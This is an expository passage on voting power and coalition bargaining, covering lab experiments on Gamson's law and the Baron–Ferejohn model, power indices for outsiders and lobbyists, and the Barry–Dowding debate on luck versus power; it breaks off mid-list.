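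Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, tested the two theories in a laboratory. Groups of three divided $30 by majority vote under the Baron–Ferejohn procedure. In one version each person had 33 votes, and in two others the votes were 45, 45 and 9. Each version had 24 to 27 new participants, and 12 to 18 people with experience of the game took part in a later session.

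The results were far from what Gamson's law predicts, which is that a person with 45 votes would keep $25 in a coalition with the person who had 9. When everyone had an equal chance of proposing, newcomers with 45 votes asked for 53 percent of the money and those with 9 asked for 48 percent. Among experienced participants the figures were 53 and 52 percent. People voted almost entirely according to what they themselves would receive, and rejected nearly every offer of less than $10, however few votes they had.

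The Baron–Ferejohn model correctly predicted that changing the number of votes would make little difference, but it greatly overstated the advantage of proposing. Successful proposers kept between 49 and 55 percent of the money, compared with the predicted two thirds.

Fréchette and colleagues then analyzed their results as if they came from real governments, relating each person's share of the money to that person's share of the votes in the winning coalition. They used the versions of the experiment in which a person's chance of proposing matched their number of votes, since larger parties also form governments more often. If Gamson's law were exactly true, the slope would be 1. It was 0.275 for experienced participants and 0.372 for newcomers, both statistically significant. Someone who saw only this analysis might conclude that having more votes brings a person more money.

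Simulated players who exactly followed the Baron–Ferejohn model produced a slope of 0.4. One of the two players with 45 votes usually proposes, and usually chooses the player with 9 as a partner. The proposer then gets two thirds of the money because it proposed, but it also has five sixths of the coalition's votes, so its size appears to explain its larger share. The small player proposes only once in eleven times, but the large players include it in 90 percent of their coalitions, so each of the three can expect a third of the money over many rounds.

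Gamson's law could therefore describe real governments fairly well even if every party in the example had the same P-power. The law concerns how governing parties divide ministries after they have agreed to govern, whereas P-power is the share a party can expect beforehand, allowing for the chance that it ends up in opposition with no ministries. So researchers testing a share index would have to include the elections after which a party got none.

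A second experiment gives another reason for caution. In *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005) had groups of five divide money under two quite different procedures, then applied the methods of the cabinet studies to both sets of results. Both sets closely resembled data from real governments, and the methods could not be used to identify which procedure had produced which set. They worked on simulated players who followed the theories exactly, but real people followed neither theory closely enough for the methods to distinguish the procedures.

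Still, the relationship between seats and ministries is stronger in real governments than in these experiments. One possible reason is that party leaders have to satisfy their own members, who may think a proportional division is fair. Ministries also give parties control over policy as well as a share of the prize, so a party that gives up the finance ministry for two minor ones loses some of that control.

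### Adding a member in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these complications because the experimenter fixes the prize and records who receives it. In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) used an experiment to test the seemingly paradoxical prediction that a member of a voting body can gain when a new member joins, even though the prize stays the same size.

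In the experiment, 160 students at the University of Nottingham bargained in groups of three or four. Each group divided 120 points, and the students received cash for their points. In the first version, the members had 3, 2 and 2 votes and a proposal needed five, so the member with 3 votes had a veto. The second version had the same votes but a quota of four, so any two members could pass a proposal. In the third, a member with 1 vote joined the others and the quota was five. Everyone could make and change proposals freely, and the first proposal with enough votes took effect. Each student played ten rounds with changing partners and changing numbers of votes, so nobody could build a reputation.

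Drouvelis and colleagues later repeated the experiment with another 160 students, using the formal procedure of the Baron–Ferejohn model and allowing up to 20 attempts to agree. The table compares average earnings in the last four of the ten rounds with the predictions of three measures.

| Votes and quota | Member | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Nucleolus | Earned, free bargaining | Earned, formal procedure |
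|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2; quota 5 | 3 votes | 80 | 72 | 120 | 91.1 | 78.7 |
| | 2 votes | 20 | 24 | 0 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
| 3, 2, 2; quota 4 | 3 votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 47.2 | 40.8 |
| | 2 votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1; quota 5 | 3 votes | 50 | 50 | 40 | 68.9 | 51.0 |
| | 2 votes | 30 | 30 | 40 | 25.1 | 30.6 |
| | 1 vote | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 7.7 |

Both experiments confirmed that existing members can gain from enlargement. When the new member joined the group in which the member with 3 votes had a veto, the members with 2 votes earned more because they no longer needed that member. More surprisingly, when the new member joined the group in which any two could win, the member with 3 votes gained, although the newcomer was useless to that member as a partner. Under free bargaining, that member's average earnings rose from 47 to 69 points.

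The member with 3 votes gained in different ways in the two experiments. After the enlargement, two members with 2 votes each could no longer win by themselves and also needed the newcomer. Under free bargaining, the member with 3 votes used this to demand more from each partner. Under the formal procedure, that member's share within a winning coalition hardly changed, but over all ten rounds it belonged to 85 percent of the smallest possible coalitions, up from 63 percent.

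The measures were less accurate at predicting amounts. Under free bargaining, the member with 3 votes in the enlarged group earned more than any of them predicted, and the newcomer earned almost nothing. In the first round, 17 of 48 groups divided the points equally, but only 2 did so in the last, as people learned that they could leave somebody out. Averages over all ten rounds therefore include rounds in which people were still learning the game. The member with a veto averaged 80.6 points over all rounds, almost exactly the Shapley–Shubik prediction, but 91.1 in the last four.

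In the second version, the order in which the screen listed members may also have affected who got what. The two members with 2 votes had the same voting strength, but the one listed second belonged to winning pairs more than twice as often as the one listed third.

Under the formal procedure, every average in the last four rounds was within two and a half points of the Shapley–Shubik prediction. This is the best result for the index in any of these tests, but it conflicts with the bargaining theory for that procedure, which predicts that the member with a veto will get 118 of the 120 points. If the last attempt fails, everyone gets nothing, so whoever proposes then can take everything, and each member can expect 40 points. One attempt earlier, the member with a veto can expect 53, because the others need its vote and it can wait for the last attempt. Repeating this reasoning back to the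 first attempt raises the figure to 118.

The students did not behave this way. Members without a veto rejected more than half of the offers of 40 points in the last four rounds, although in theory they should accept 2. The member with a veto ended up with about 80 points, which is also halfway between an equal share of 40 and the entire prize. A compromise between fairness and bargaining strength would produce the same number as Shapley's axioms, so the match doesn't show that the axioms describe how people bargain.

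The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices give the same predictions in the second and third versions. They differ only when there is a veto, and in that case the Shapley–Shubik predictions were closer to the results under both procedures.

Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009), in *Power and preferences*, confirmed the basic findings of the free-bargaining experiment with new data. They also gave some members a reason to prefer particular partners. Even small preferences significantly changed how much each member received, which limits how well any a priori measure could forecast the division of a real prize.

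### How much depends on the procedure

The two Nottingham experiments used the same votes, quotas and prize, yet the member with 3 votes in the enlarged group earned 69 points in one and 51 in the other. Fréchette and colleagues made the same comparison with five people and a larger difference in votes. They gave one person 3 votes and the other four 1 vote each, and asked the group to divide $60 by majority. The person with 3 votes needed only one partner to win, while the other four could win without that person only if they all agreed.

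The first procedure again followed the Baron–Ferejohn model, in which a member proposes a complete division. Under the second, members took turns saying how much they wanted for themselves until the demands of some majority totaled no more than $60. In theory, the member with 3 votes should expect 43 percent of the money under the first procedure and 73 percent under the second. That member's Shapley–Shubik index is 60 percent under both, because the votes and the quota are the same.

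With complete proposals, experienced participants with 3 votes received 67 percent of the money when they proposed and 48 percent when someone else invited them into a coalition. With individual demands, they received 81 percent when they made the first demand and 65 percent otherwise. Adjusting for their chance of going first and for the times others left them out, they could expect roughly half of the money under the first procedure and two thirds or a little more under the second. These figures are imprecise because only a handful of people played this role, but they suggest that the procedure matters, though less than the theories predict, and that the Shapley–Shubik index falls between the two results.

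One reason people don't exploit their full advantage may be that it is hard to see. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) studies three parties who have at most three attempts to agree, after which each receives a fixed fallback payment. A party's bargaining position depends on its fallback, but also on who will propose next and whom that person will leave out. A party with a high fallback may therefore accept a smaller share than one with a low fallback, because it can expect nothing if the current proposal fails. A proposer who can't work this out may settle for a more equal division.

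### Large shareholders

Another possible test uses companies with two classes of shares that pay the same dividend but carry different numbers of votes. If investors pay more for the class with more votes, the difference is the price of the extra votes. The prize, in the sense of P-power, would have to be something that those in control can keep from the other shareholders, such as a contract on generous terms with another firm they own. Ordinary profits do not count, because every share receives the same dividend.

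In the company from the last section, one investor has 400 of the 1,000 shares and 600 people have one each. If control is worth $1 million, the Shapley–Shubik index implies that the investor can expect about $666,000, or $1,660 per vote, while the small shareholders together can expect $334,000, or about $560 per vote. The stock market price of a single share would therefore understate what each vote is worth to the investor. The price would also be hard to interpret, because a buyer might pay extra for votes to share in the benefits of control, to influence the company's decisions, or to sell the votes later to somebody who wants to take the company over.

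Leech's study used expert judgments instead of prices, and found that the Banzhaf index matched them much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a paper on the International Monetary Fund's governing board, cites Leech for the broader finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's actual influence in bodies with a few large holders and many small ones. It recommends against using the index in such bodies.

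An expert who thinks the investor with 40 percent controls the company will agree with the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which is practically 1 for that investor. This is a judgment about influence, so it counts against using the Shapley–Shubik index to measure control, but it can't show that the index is wrong about shares of a prize.

The experts may also have been right for a different reason, which is that many small shareholders don't vote. If half of the 600 don't vote and the company counts only the votes cast, the investor has 400 votes out of 700 and decides everything alone. The Banzhaf index would then give nearly the right answer for the investor, even though it wrongly assumes that all the small shareholders vote by tossing coins.

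### Where the tests disagree

The nucleolus explains budget shares about as well as the Shapley–Shubik index does, but in the laboratory it was usually less accurate. The laboratory result seems the more reliable guide to shares, because an equation for the budget also includes farming, income and a constant, which can make up for a poor forecast of what a country's votes are worth. The laboratory predictions had no other variables to compensate, so a prediction of 120 points against earnings of 79 counted as a large error.

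The disagreement between laboratory results and evidence from real governments is harder to resolve. Experienced participants with 45 votes asked for no more than those with 9, while parties with more seats seem to get more ministries than their bargaining strength alone would explain. The participants were students who had drawn their votes at random, so they had little reason to think they deserved more money for having more votes. A party that won 45 seats in an election can say that its voters entitle it to a larger part of the government, and its partners may accept this even when they could form a majority without that party.

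## Including someone who gains but has no vote

Everyone in these tests had a vote. But a building company with no seat on a council may earn millions if the council approves a bridge. Felsenthal and Machover note that the theory allows adding the company to the list of voters with a weight of zero, but they call this silly, because a voter with no weight is always a dummy.

Both measures therefore give the company zero. The members' figures don't change, because each split of their votes now appears twice, once with the company saying yes and once with it saying no. The company's profit doesn't affect the results because neither formula includes it.

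The prize goes only to those who vote with the winning side, so money that reaches a non-voter some other way isn't P-power in the strict sense. Felsenthal and Machover accept that a decision may affect people who have no vote, but say that such gains and losses are unrelated to I-power, the voters' a priori influence.

An outsider scores above zero only if it has some connection to the council, such as a claim on the money, control over a member's vote or a right to refuse consent. The examples of all three below use the invented council in which one member has 4 votes, six have 1 vote each and the quota is 6. Without an outsider, the large member's influence is 0.875 and its Shapley–Shubik share is 0.571, while the corresponding figures for each small member are 0.094 and 0.071. The figures for outsiders come from applying the same formulas to this council, not from studies of real ones.

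### A claim on the money

Suppose the council has a million dollars to divide, but a contract entitles the outsider to 60 percent of it before the members receive anything. The outsider gets $600,000 however the members vote. The members divide the remaining $400,000, and the large member can expect 4/7 of that, or about $229,000. Its expected share of the original prize has fallen from 0.571 to 0.229, but nobody's influence has changed, and the outsider still has none.

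The outsider's 0.6 is a safer forecast than any member's share because it does not depend on a theory of bargaining. Under the nucleolus, the large member would get 0.16 instead of 0.229, but the outsider would still get 0.6.

However, the wording of the contract matters a great deal. If the outsider has a claim to 60 percent of the large member's winnings instead of 60 percent of the whole prize, it can expect only $343,000. The large member is left with the same $229,000 as before, and the small members keep their full shares. The outsider's income now depends on how well the large member bargains, and the outsider gets nothing if the six small members win without the large member.

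A claim on members' winnings can also change how they behave. If it covers only cash, they have a reason to take their winnings as jobs or buildings instead.

### Control of votes

If the outsider can tell the large member how to vote, the outsider has that member's influence of 0.875, and the large member has none of its own. This fits the existing theory because Felsenthal and Machover count people who always act together as a single voter.

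Suppose the outsider also controls two of the small members. It now has six votes, enough to pass anything, and the other four members can pass nothing without it. Its influence is therefore 1, and those four are dummies. The three separate measures add up to 0.875 + 0.09375 + 0.09375 = 1.0625, which is impossible for a probability.

Adding the separate influences gives the wrong total only when the outsider acquires a third member's vote. The influence of any two members' votes together equals the sum of their separate influences, so the large member's vote and one small vote give 0.96875. A direct count gives the same figure, since an outsider with these five votes is decisive in 31 of the 32 ways the other five members can vote. The exception is when they all vote no. A second small vote can therefore add only 1/32, a third of its influence alone.

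Small votes have a different effect if the outsider doesn't control the large member. Controlling one small member then gives the outsider an influence of 0.094, controlling three gives 0.31, and controlling all six gives 1. The six members' separate measures add up to only 0.56, so what a vote adds depends on which others the outsider already controls.

These figures assume that the large member always obeys the outsider. If the outsider can direct it only half the time, the outsider's influence through that member falls to about 0.44. Controlling a vote also does not entitle the outsider to the winnings. When the council divides a prize, the large member may vote as instructed and keep the money, which leaves the outsider with influence but no share.

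### What a vote is worth to a buyer

Felsenthal and Machover describe an outsider who has no vote but gains a million if a proposal passes and loses a million if it fails. This outsider would be willing to pay for control of a member's vote. They proved that if the outsider knows nothing about how the members will vote, control of one vote is worth exactly that vote's Penrose–Banzhaf measure, in millions. They credit the observation to Peter Morriss.

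If all seven council members vote by coin toss, a proposal passes in 58 of the 128 possible splits. The outsider gains $1 million in those and loses $1 million in the other 70, so on average it loses about $94,000. If it buys the large member's vote and uses it to vote yes, the proposal passes in 57 of the 64 ways the small members can vote, and the outsider gains about $781,000 on average. Having the vote therefore improves its average result by $875,000, which in millions equals the large member's influence of 0.875.

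The general proof is short. Buying a vote changes the result only if the seller would have voted no and the vote is decisive. The first has probability 1/2. The second has probability ψ, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, and doesn't depend on which way the seller would have voted. When both happen, the outsider gains 1 instead of losing 1, a difference of 2. The vote is therefore worth

$$\tfrac12\times\psi\times 2=\psi$$

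A buyer who would gain $1 million if the proposal passed but lose nothing if it failed has half as much at stake, so the large member's vote is worth only $437,500 to that buyer.

Machover points out that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure can be read as an expected payoff to an outsider who buys the vote, rather than to the voter. The theorem gives the most that the outsider should pay, but the price the seller can charge depends on who else is selling.

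### A right to refuse consent

An outsider may also have a legal right to block whatever the council passes. This makes it an eighth voter with a veto, even if it is not listed as a member. It is decisive whenever the seven members would pass a proposal, so its influence is 58/128, or 0.453. The members' votes matter only if the outsider agrees, which halves their influence. The large member's influence falls to 0.4375.

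The outsider's Shapley–Shubik index is 13/28, or 0.464. In a random order, the outsider is equally likely to have anywhere from zero to seven members before it, and it is the pivot if those members have enough votes between them. Two or fewer never do. Three, four or five do if the large member is among them, which has probability 3/7, 4/7 or 5/7. Six or seven always do. Averaging over the eight positions gives

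$$\frac18\left(\frac37+\frac47+\frac57+1+1\right)=\frac{13}{28}$$

The large member's index falls to 9/28, or 0.321, and each small member's falls to 1/28.

A right to refuse consent gives an outsider much more power to prevent action than to initiate it. On Coleman's measures, the outsider's power to prevent action is 1 and its power to initiate it is only 0.29. If it controlled the large member's vote instead, the figures would be 0.97 and 0.80. An outsider that wants the bridge built should therefore prefer the vote, while one that wants to stop all bridges does slightly better with the right to refuse consent.

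The outsider's share of a prize is much less certain than its influence. The nucleolus gives it the whole prize because only the outsider belongs to every winning coalition, but Felsenthal's index gives it a quarter.

Esposito, Guerci and colleagues (2010), in *An experimental study on learning about voting powers*, tested how much a veto is worth by having 116 participants in Japan and France divide 100 points in groups of four. In one version the members had 6, 4, 2 and 2 votes and a proposal needed 10, so the member with 6 had a veto. The Shapley–Shubik index predicts 58 points for that member and the nucleolus predicts all 100. By the eighth round, members with this kind of veto were averaging more than 58 points but less than 100. When two members had a veto, they soon learned to split all the points equally between themselves.

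These results are preliminary, but they agree with the free-bargaining results of the Nottingham experiment, where the member with a veto also ended up between the two predictions. They suggest that 0.464 may be too low for an outsider that has learned how strong its position is. But everyone with a veto in these experiments could also propose divisions. An outsider that can only accept or reject a finished plan, with no second attempt, would be in a much weaker position.

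### One lobbyist

In 1714 George Lockhart published a list of 32 members of the Scottish Parliament who he said had taken bribes over the 1707 union with England. The alleged bribes ranged from £11 2s to £12,325 for the Duke of Queensberry. Young (1977) begins *Power, Prices, and Incomes in Voting Systems* with this list and asks what price each member of a voting body could command.

In Young's model, every member names a price, and a single lobbyist buys the cheapest set of votes that can pass the bill. If nobody has a veto and there is no minimum price, competition drives bribes down to zero, because the lobbyist can replace anyone who asks for more. Young thinks this is unrealistic because taking a bribe carries risks, and so gives every member a minimum price.

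Some members can then charge more than the minimum. Young (1977), in *Lobbying and Campaigning with Applications to the Measure of Power*, gives the example of a New York City board in 1975. Three citywide officials had 4 votes each, five borough presidents had 2 each, and decisions needed a majority. If everyone's minimum is $1,000, the three officials are the cheapest majority. Each of them can raise his price to $2,000, because only above that would the lobbyist save money by replacing him with two borough presidents.

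In the seven-member council, with the same minimum price, the lobbyist's cheapest choice is the large member and two small ones. They would cost $3,000, compared with $6,000 for all six small members, so the large member can raise its price to $4,000. The lobbyist then pays $6,000 in total, even if the bill is worth a million dollars to it. The large member's vote could be worth as much as $875,000 to an outsider, but competition from the small members limits its price to $4,000.

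The sellers would earn more if they agreed not to compete. The five borough presidents had only 10 of the 22 votes, so every majority needed at least one of the three citywide officials, who could have demanded a huge sum by acting together. Young considers such a pact fragile, partly because the lobbyist would typically pay only some of its members, and the others would have to trust them to share.

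A member with a veto needs no pact, because the lobbyist cannot replace that member and the model sets no upper limit on the price. An outsider with a right to refuse consent could therefore make a great deal of money by selling that consent. The US president's veto is weaker because Congress can override it, and Young calculates its price. A bill needs 218 representatives and 51 senators with the president's support, but 290 and 67 without it. That is 88 more people, so the president can charge 88 times as much as an ordinary legislator to help pass a bill. When blocking a bill, the president replaces only 17 senators and so can charge 17 times as much.

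A high price doesn't guarantee a high income, because the lobbyist may buy other votes. Young compared expected income with the two indices for the Nassau County board in New York, where six members had between 2 and 31 votes. No member could charge more than the minimum, but the lobbyist would bribe the larger members more often. Each of the two largest members could expect 30 percent of the bribes, compared with a Shapley–Shubik index of 28.3 percent and a Banzhaf index of 27.8 percent. Each of the smallest could expect 3.3 percent, less than its share under either index.

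### Two lobbyists

The price of a vote changes if somebody is paying for the opposite result. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying*, study a game in which a lobby that wants a bill makes its offers first, and an opposing lobby then responds. The first lobby must pay enough to make every blocking group too expensive for the second.

Suppose the opposing lobby has $100,000 to spend on the seven-member council, and the members care only about money. The large member and any one small member can block the bill, and so can any five small members. The first lobby's cheapest defense is to offer $80,000 to the large member and $20,000 to each of the six small ones, because each blocking group would then cost the opponent its whole budget. This takes $200,000, twice the opponent's budget, and the first lobby has to pay all seven members although six votes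 would pass the bill.

The large member gets 40 percent of the money, which is proportional to its votes and well below its Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf index. Le Breton and colleagues also found that prices have little to do with either index under the real voting rules they examined. Young (1978), in *The allocation of funds in lobbying and campaigning*, found that when two opponents have unequal resources, the result is essentially the nucleolus, which in this council is proportional to votes.

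Large voters should do better when two lobbyists with equal budgets make their offers at the same time. *The Market Value of Votes* (Montero, Possajennikov and Sefton, 2011) considers a body whose members have 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and need 3 to pass a bill. In theory, the lobbyists should offer half their money to the member with 2 votes. That member can replace two of the others, but offering it twice as much as each of them would give it only 40 percent.

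*Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this theory on students at the University of Nottingham. Each student played 45 rounds against the same opponent. In each round, both students had 120 tokens to bid for voters, and each voter went to the higher bidder. Whoever won the majority of votes earned 50 pence. The table gives the percentages for the large voter.

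| Votes | Needed to win | Share of the votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Predicted share of the bids | Actual share of the bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 43 | 60 | 58 | 49 |

With five voters, the students clearly bid more for the large voter than its share of the votes would justify, but less than the theory predicts. With four voters, the difference from a proportional share could easily be due to chance. In a control version with three equal voters, the one listed first on the screen received 35 percent of the tokens instead of a third, so a difference of two points may mean little. Students with only 5 tokens to spend offered the large voter more, about 45 percent with four voters and 57 percent with five.

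The theory also predicts that lobbyists will usually bid for more votes than they need, because they can't see each other's bids. Suppose there are three equal voters and a rival always puts 60 tokens on each of two voters, chosen at random. Bids of 61, 58 and 1 win two times out of three, because the single token wins the third vote whenever the rival ignores that voter. With four or five voters, the students bid for only as many votes as they needed about 30 percent of the time, although the theory says they should do so less than 10 percent of the time.

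The voters in this experiment were items on a screen and the tokens were worthless outside the game, so the experiment shows how people bid for votes but not what real voters would demand or whether they would keep their promises. A lobbyist who could keep unspent money might also bid far less than the participants did.

Montero and colleagues point out that the theorem about the value of a vote may not apply once two lobbyists are bidding, because the members may no longer vote independently or be equally likely to vote yes or no. They also note that Felsenthal and Machover themselves reject using the theorem to turn the Penrose–Banzhaf measure into a measure of P-power.

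### When votes are predictable

An outsider may know how the members usually vote. Suppose each small member votes yes with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All six then vote yes 53 percent of the time, and the proposal passes however the large member votes. The large member is therefore decisive only about 47 percent of the time, rather than 87.5 percent.

The table shows how this changes the outsider's influence. The large member still votes by tossing a coin, unless the outsider controls its vote.

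| The outsider's position | Influence if everyone tosses a coin | Influence if small members say yes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No connection, or only a claim on the money | 0 | 0 |
| Controls the large member's vote | 0.875 | 0.469 |
| Controls the large member's vote and two small ones | 1 | 1 |
| Can refuse consent | 0.453 | 0.766 |

The right to refuse consent gives more influence when the council approves more proposals, because there are more proposals to block. Complete control doesn't depend on how the others vote, and neither does a claim on 60 percent of the prize, as long as the council eventually divides it.

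When votes are predictable, how often a vote is decisive also no longer determines what it is worth. Suppose the large member, like the others, votes yes 90 percent of the time, and an outsider has a million dollars to gain or lose. An outsider who wants the proposal to pass should pay at most $94,000 for the large member's vote, since the member would probably vote yes anyway. To an outsider who wants the proposal to fail, the same vote is worth $843,000. If all the members voted by coin toss, the vote would be worth $875,000 to either outsider.

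Some members may refuse to sell their votes. Young's model can include them by giving them an infinite price, which can greatly change the other members' prices. If the large member of the council refuses all bribes and opposes the bill, a lobbyist needs all six small members. Each of them can then block the purchase, and so can hold out for almost any sum.

### Choosing how to include the outsider

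The choice among the three calculations depends on how the outsider is connected to the decision, not on how much it stands to gain. A company with a claim on the money gets paid even if it never contacts a council member. Its share depends on the terms of the contract, including what the percentage applies to and whether other creditors are paid first, and on whether the council could direct the money in a way that avoids the claim.

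Claiming that an outsider controls a member's vote requires evidence that the member would have voted differently if the outsider had asked. A record of voting the way the outsider wants isn't enough, because the member may agree with the outsider. Better evidence is a signed proxy, a payment that depends on the vote, or a member who changes sides when the outsider does. If the outsider sometimes fails to get its way, its influence should be proportionally lower. A lobbyist's budget is even weaker evidence, because what it buys depends on the members' prices and on whether an opponent is also bidding.

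The text of the law or agreement is the first place to look for the limits of a right to refuse consent. The right may cover only some decisions, or the council may be able to override a refusal, as Congress can override the president. An unused veto may still be powerful, since members tend not to propose what they expect the outsider to reject. Drafts that the council abandoned after hearing from the outsider would be useful evidence of this.

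An outsider can have more than one connection. If the building company has a claim on 60 percent of the prize and also controls the large member's vote, its influence is 0.875 and its expected share of the prize is 60 percent. If it also collects the large member's winnings, its expected share rises to about 83 percent. If the company has no connection, one can report only how much it stands to earn from the bridge.

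## Deciding whether gain without action counts as power

Suppose the building company has no claim on the council's money, controls no votes and cannot refuse consent, but for thirty years the council has approved every bridge the company hoped to build. The company never lobbied because it never needed to. The council members may like bridges, or they may keep in mind that the company employs a third of the town. The voting record would be the same either way. Political theorists have disagreed since 1980 about whether someone in the company's position has power.

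### Luck and the ability to overcome opposition

Brian Barry started the argument in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and of decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. The two add up to a person's chance of success. In Penrose's arithmetic, France's success rate of 42/64 in 1958 was 32/64 luck and 10/64 decisiveness.

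Decisiveness depends on what other people happen to want, so Barry does not equate it with power. A member of a five-person committee whose four colleagues always agree with her gets her way every time and is never decisive, but her vote would settle the matter if the other four split evenly. Barry defines power as the ability to overcome opposition, so a person has more power if he or she would be decisive against a wider range of unfavorable preferences. Lukes and Haglund give an example from international relations. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

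A record of success therefore reveals little about power. The table describes two invented companies that each want to avoid a tax.

| Chance of avoiding the tax | If the company stays silent | If it lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, friendly council | 90% | 95% |
| Company A, hostile council | 20% | 80% |
| Company B, friendly council | 90% | 95% |
| Company B, hostile council | 20% | 20% |

Both companies have a luck of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 0.05 while their councils are friendly. Only a hostile council would reveal that company A can overcome opposition and company B can't.

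### Systematic luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to whole groups. In an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher* magazine, he said that two puzzles had led him to it. One came from the study of voting power, where someone in a permanent majority always wins but has no more voting power than those who always lose. The other was British farming after the Second World War. Farmers were about 2 percent of voters and not concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet both Conservative and Labour governments often did what farmers wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers.

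Dowding calls it systematic luck when the way society is arranged gives a group what it wants without the group having to act. His main example is the owners of capital. A government that has to win the next election can't plan far enough ahead to replace capitalism, so the owners keep their position without having to defend it. Dowding allows that they may have power as well, and his test is whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests, which they couldn't do if they were only lucky.

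He wants to distinguish luck from power to avoid what he calls the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them. Many groups fail because they cannot organize. All the members would gain from a joint effort, but each does better by leaving the work to the others. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, and it can arise without anybody planning it.

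Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken across all possible worlds that differ only in what other people want. If every combination of the other members' preferences counts equally, this definition gives Luxembourg a power of 1/2 in 1958, although its vote could change nothing. Correcting the definition requires subtracting Luxembourg's chance of getting what it wanted anyway, as Barry's notion of decisiveness does.

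### Voters, consumers and owners of capital

Barry did not accept Dowding's interpretation of his idea. In *Capitalists rule ok?*, Barry (2002) asked whether the owners of capital can have power over a government even if nobody observes them doing anything. He argued that they do if voters have power over politicians and consumers have power over producers, because any reason to deny that the owners of capital have power would be an equally good reason to deny that voters and consumers do.

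The relationships between voters and governments, customers and bakers, and investors and finance ministers work in much the same way. A government drops an unpopular tax because it expects to lose votes, although no voter has contacted it. A baker stops making a loaf that customers don't buy. A finance minister abandons a tax on profits because investors would otherwise move their money abroad. In each case many people, each deciding separately, give someone else a strong reason to do what suits them. Anyone who says the investors were merely lucky that the minister cared about investment would therefore also have to say the voters were merely lucky that the government wanted to stay in office.

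Dowding accepted that voters collectively have power over governments. Barry replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) that this is the most doubtful of the three cases. A possible reason for doubt is that voters choose among a few candidates every few years, while investors can move their money at any time.

One way to separate the cases is to say that power must be deliberate. Dowding defines "social power" as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. A person who votes to punish a government means to change how politicians behave. A shopper who buys a different loaf usually just prefers it, and an investor who moves money abroad may just want a better return. But requiring deliberateness would deny power to consumers as well as investors, and to the many voters who simply pick the candidate they like best. Barry considers such restrictions arbitrary.

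His argument is a convincing case for treating the three groups alike. It doesn't by itself prove that owners of capital have power, because someone could consistently deny that any of the three groups does. Few people would take that position, since it would mean that voters are only lucky when a government does what they want.

The two also disagreed about whether to measure power by resources. In the interview, Dowding lists as resources information, authority, the means to make threats and offers, the ability to change people's incentives unconditionally, as a tax does, and reputation. Dowding (2003) argues in *Resources, power and systematic luck* that his definitions lead to fewer anomalies than Barry's and give empirical research a better foundation. Barry objects that power is the ability to get people to do what you want, and that people with plenty of resources may still lack it.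 He accuses Dowding of avoiding this problem by calling whatever else they need another resource. Dowding's approach has a practical advantage, because researchers can measure a company's money more easily than its ability to get its way. But the company's money is a poor guide to its power if the officials concerned cannot be bought or frightened.

### What keeps the pattern going

Lukes and Haglund object to the word "luck". Winning a lottery once is luck, but they think a lasting match between one group's interests and what a society does needs an explanation that luck doesn't provide. They point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries. The power of capital owners therefore depends partly on political choices, and calling it luck draws attention away from those choices.

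They also accuse Dowding of ignoring history. A social position can look arbitrary today and still be the result of what people did in the past. They cite John Gaventa's study of Appalachian mining, where the mine owners first won open conflicts, then gained control over which issues came up, and eventually could count on the miners to acquiesce. An observer who arrived at that last stage would have seen owners getting what they wanted without trying.

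Collective action problems can have a similar history. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law does little to protect them from being fired for it, and because companies can hold out longer in a dispute. In the South, racist attitudes kept striking white workers from joining with black workers against mining companies. Explaining such failures only by the group's own characteristics would be misleading.

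Lukes and Haglund see no reason why power must involve intention or action. Investors may put people out of work without knowing they exist. The United States showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whereas a weaker country might have had to give in or bargain for an exemption.

The Scandinavian comparison shows that owners' position depends on political choices, but it does not show who made those choices or why. A law that benefits owners may have passed for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Lukes and Haglund themselves accept that one must demonstrate power in each case rather than assume it.

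Dowding answered in the interview that luck is not the same as chance. He said most people would call someone who wins $1 million at odds of 1,000 to 1 luckier than someone who wins $1,000 at odds of 10 million to 1, even though the $1 million win was far more probable. If luck also depends on how much a person gains, a predictable advantage can count as luck.

He agreed with Lukes that power and privilege reproduce themselves. But he distinguished between people who act to preserve a privilege and a process that preserves it without anyone's direction, because the two require different remedies. Suppose a tax on companies stays low because the companies pay politicians. Banning those payments might raise the tax. If the tax stays low instead because every government fears losing investment to neighboring countries, the ban would not raise it, and the governments would need to agree on a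 common tax.

This is Dowding's best argument, but it doesn't depend on the word "luck". One could say that companies have power in both situations but use it deliberately only when they pay the politicians, and the remedies would be the same.

Dowding is also closer to his critics than the term "systematic luck" suggests. He told Boag that finance capitalists can intervene but mostly don't need to, so by his own test they have power as well as luck. In a later reply to commentators on the reissue of his book *Rational Choice and Political Power*, he still maintains that powerlessness depends on collective action problems. He adds that when oppressed people fight back, as in the Black Lives Matter movement, the actions of people and institutions reveal the power of the oppressors. On this view, power can exist long before anyone sees it used.

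### Questions that separate benefit from power

The dispute suggests three questions to ask about anyone who regularly gains without acting:

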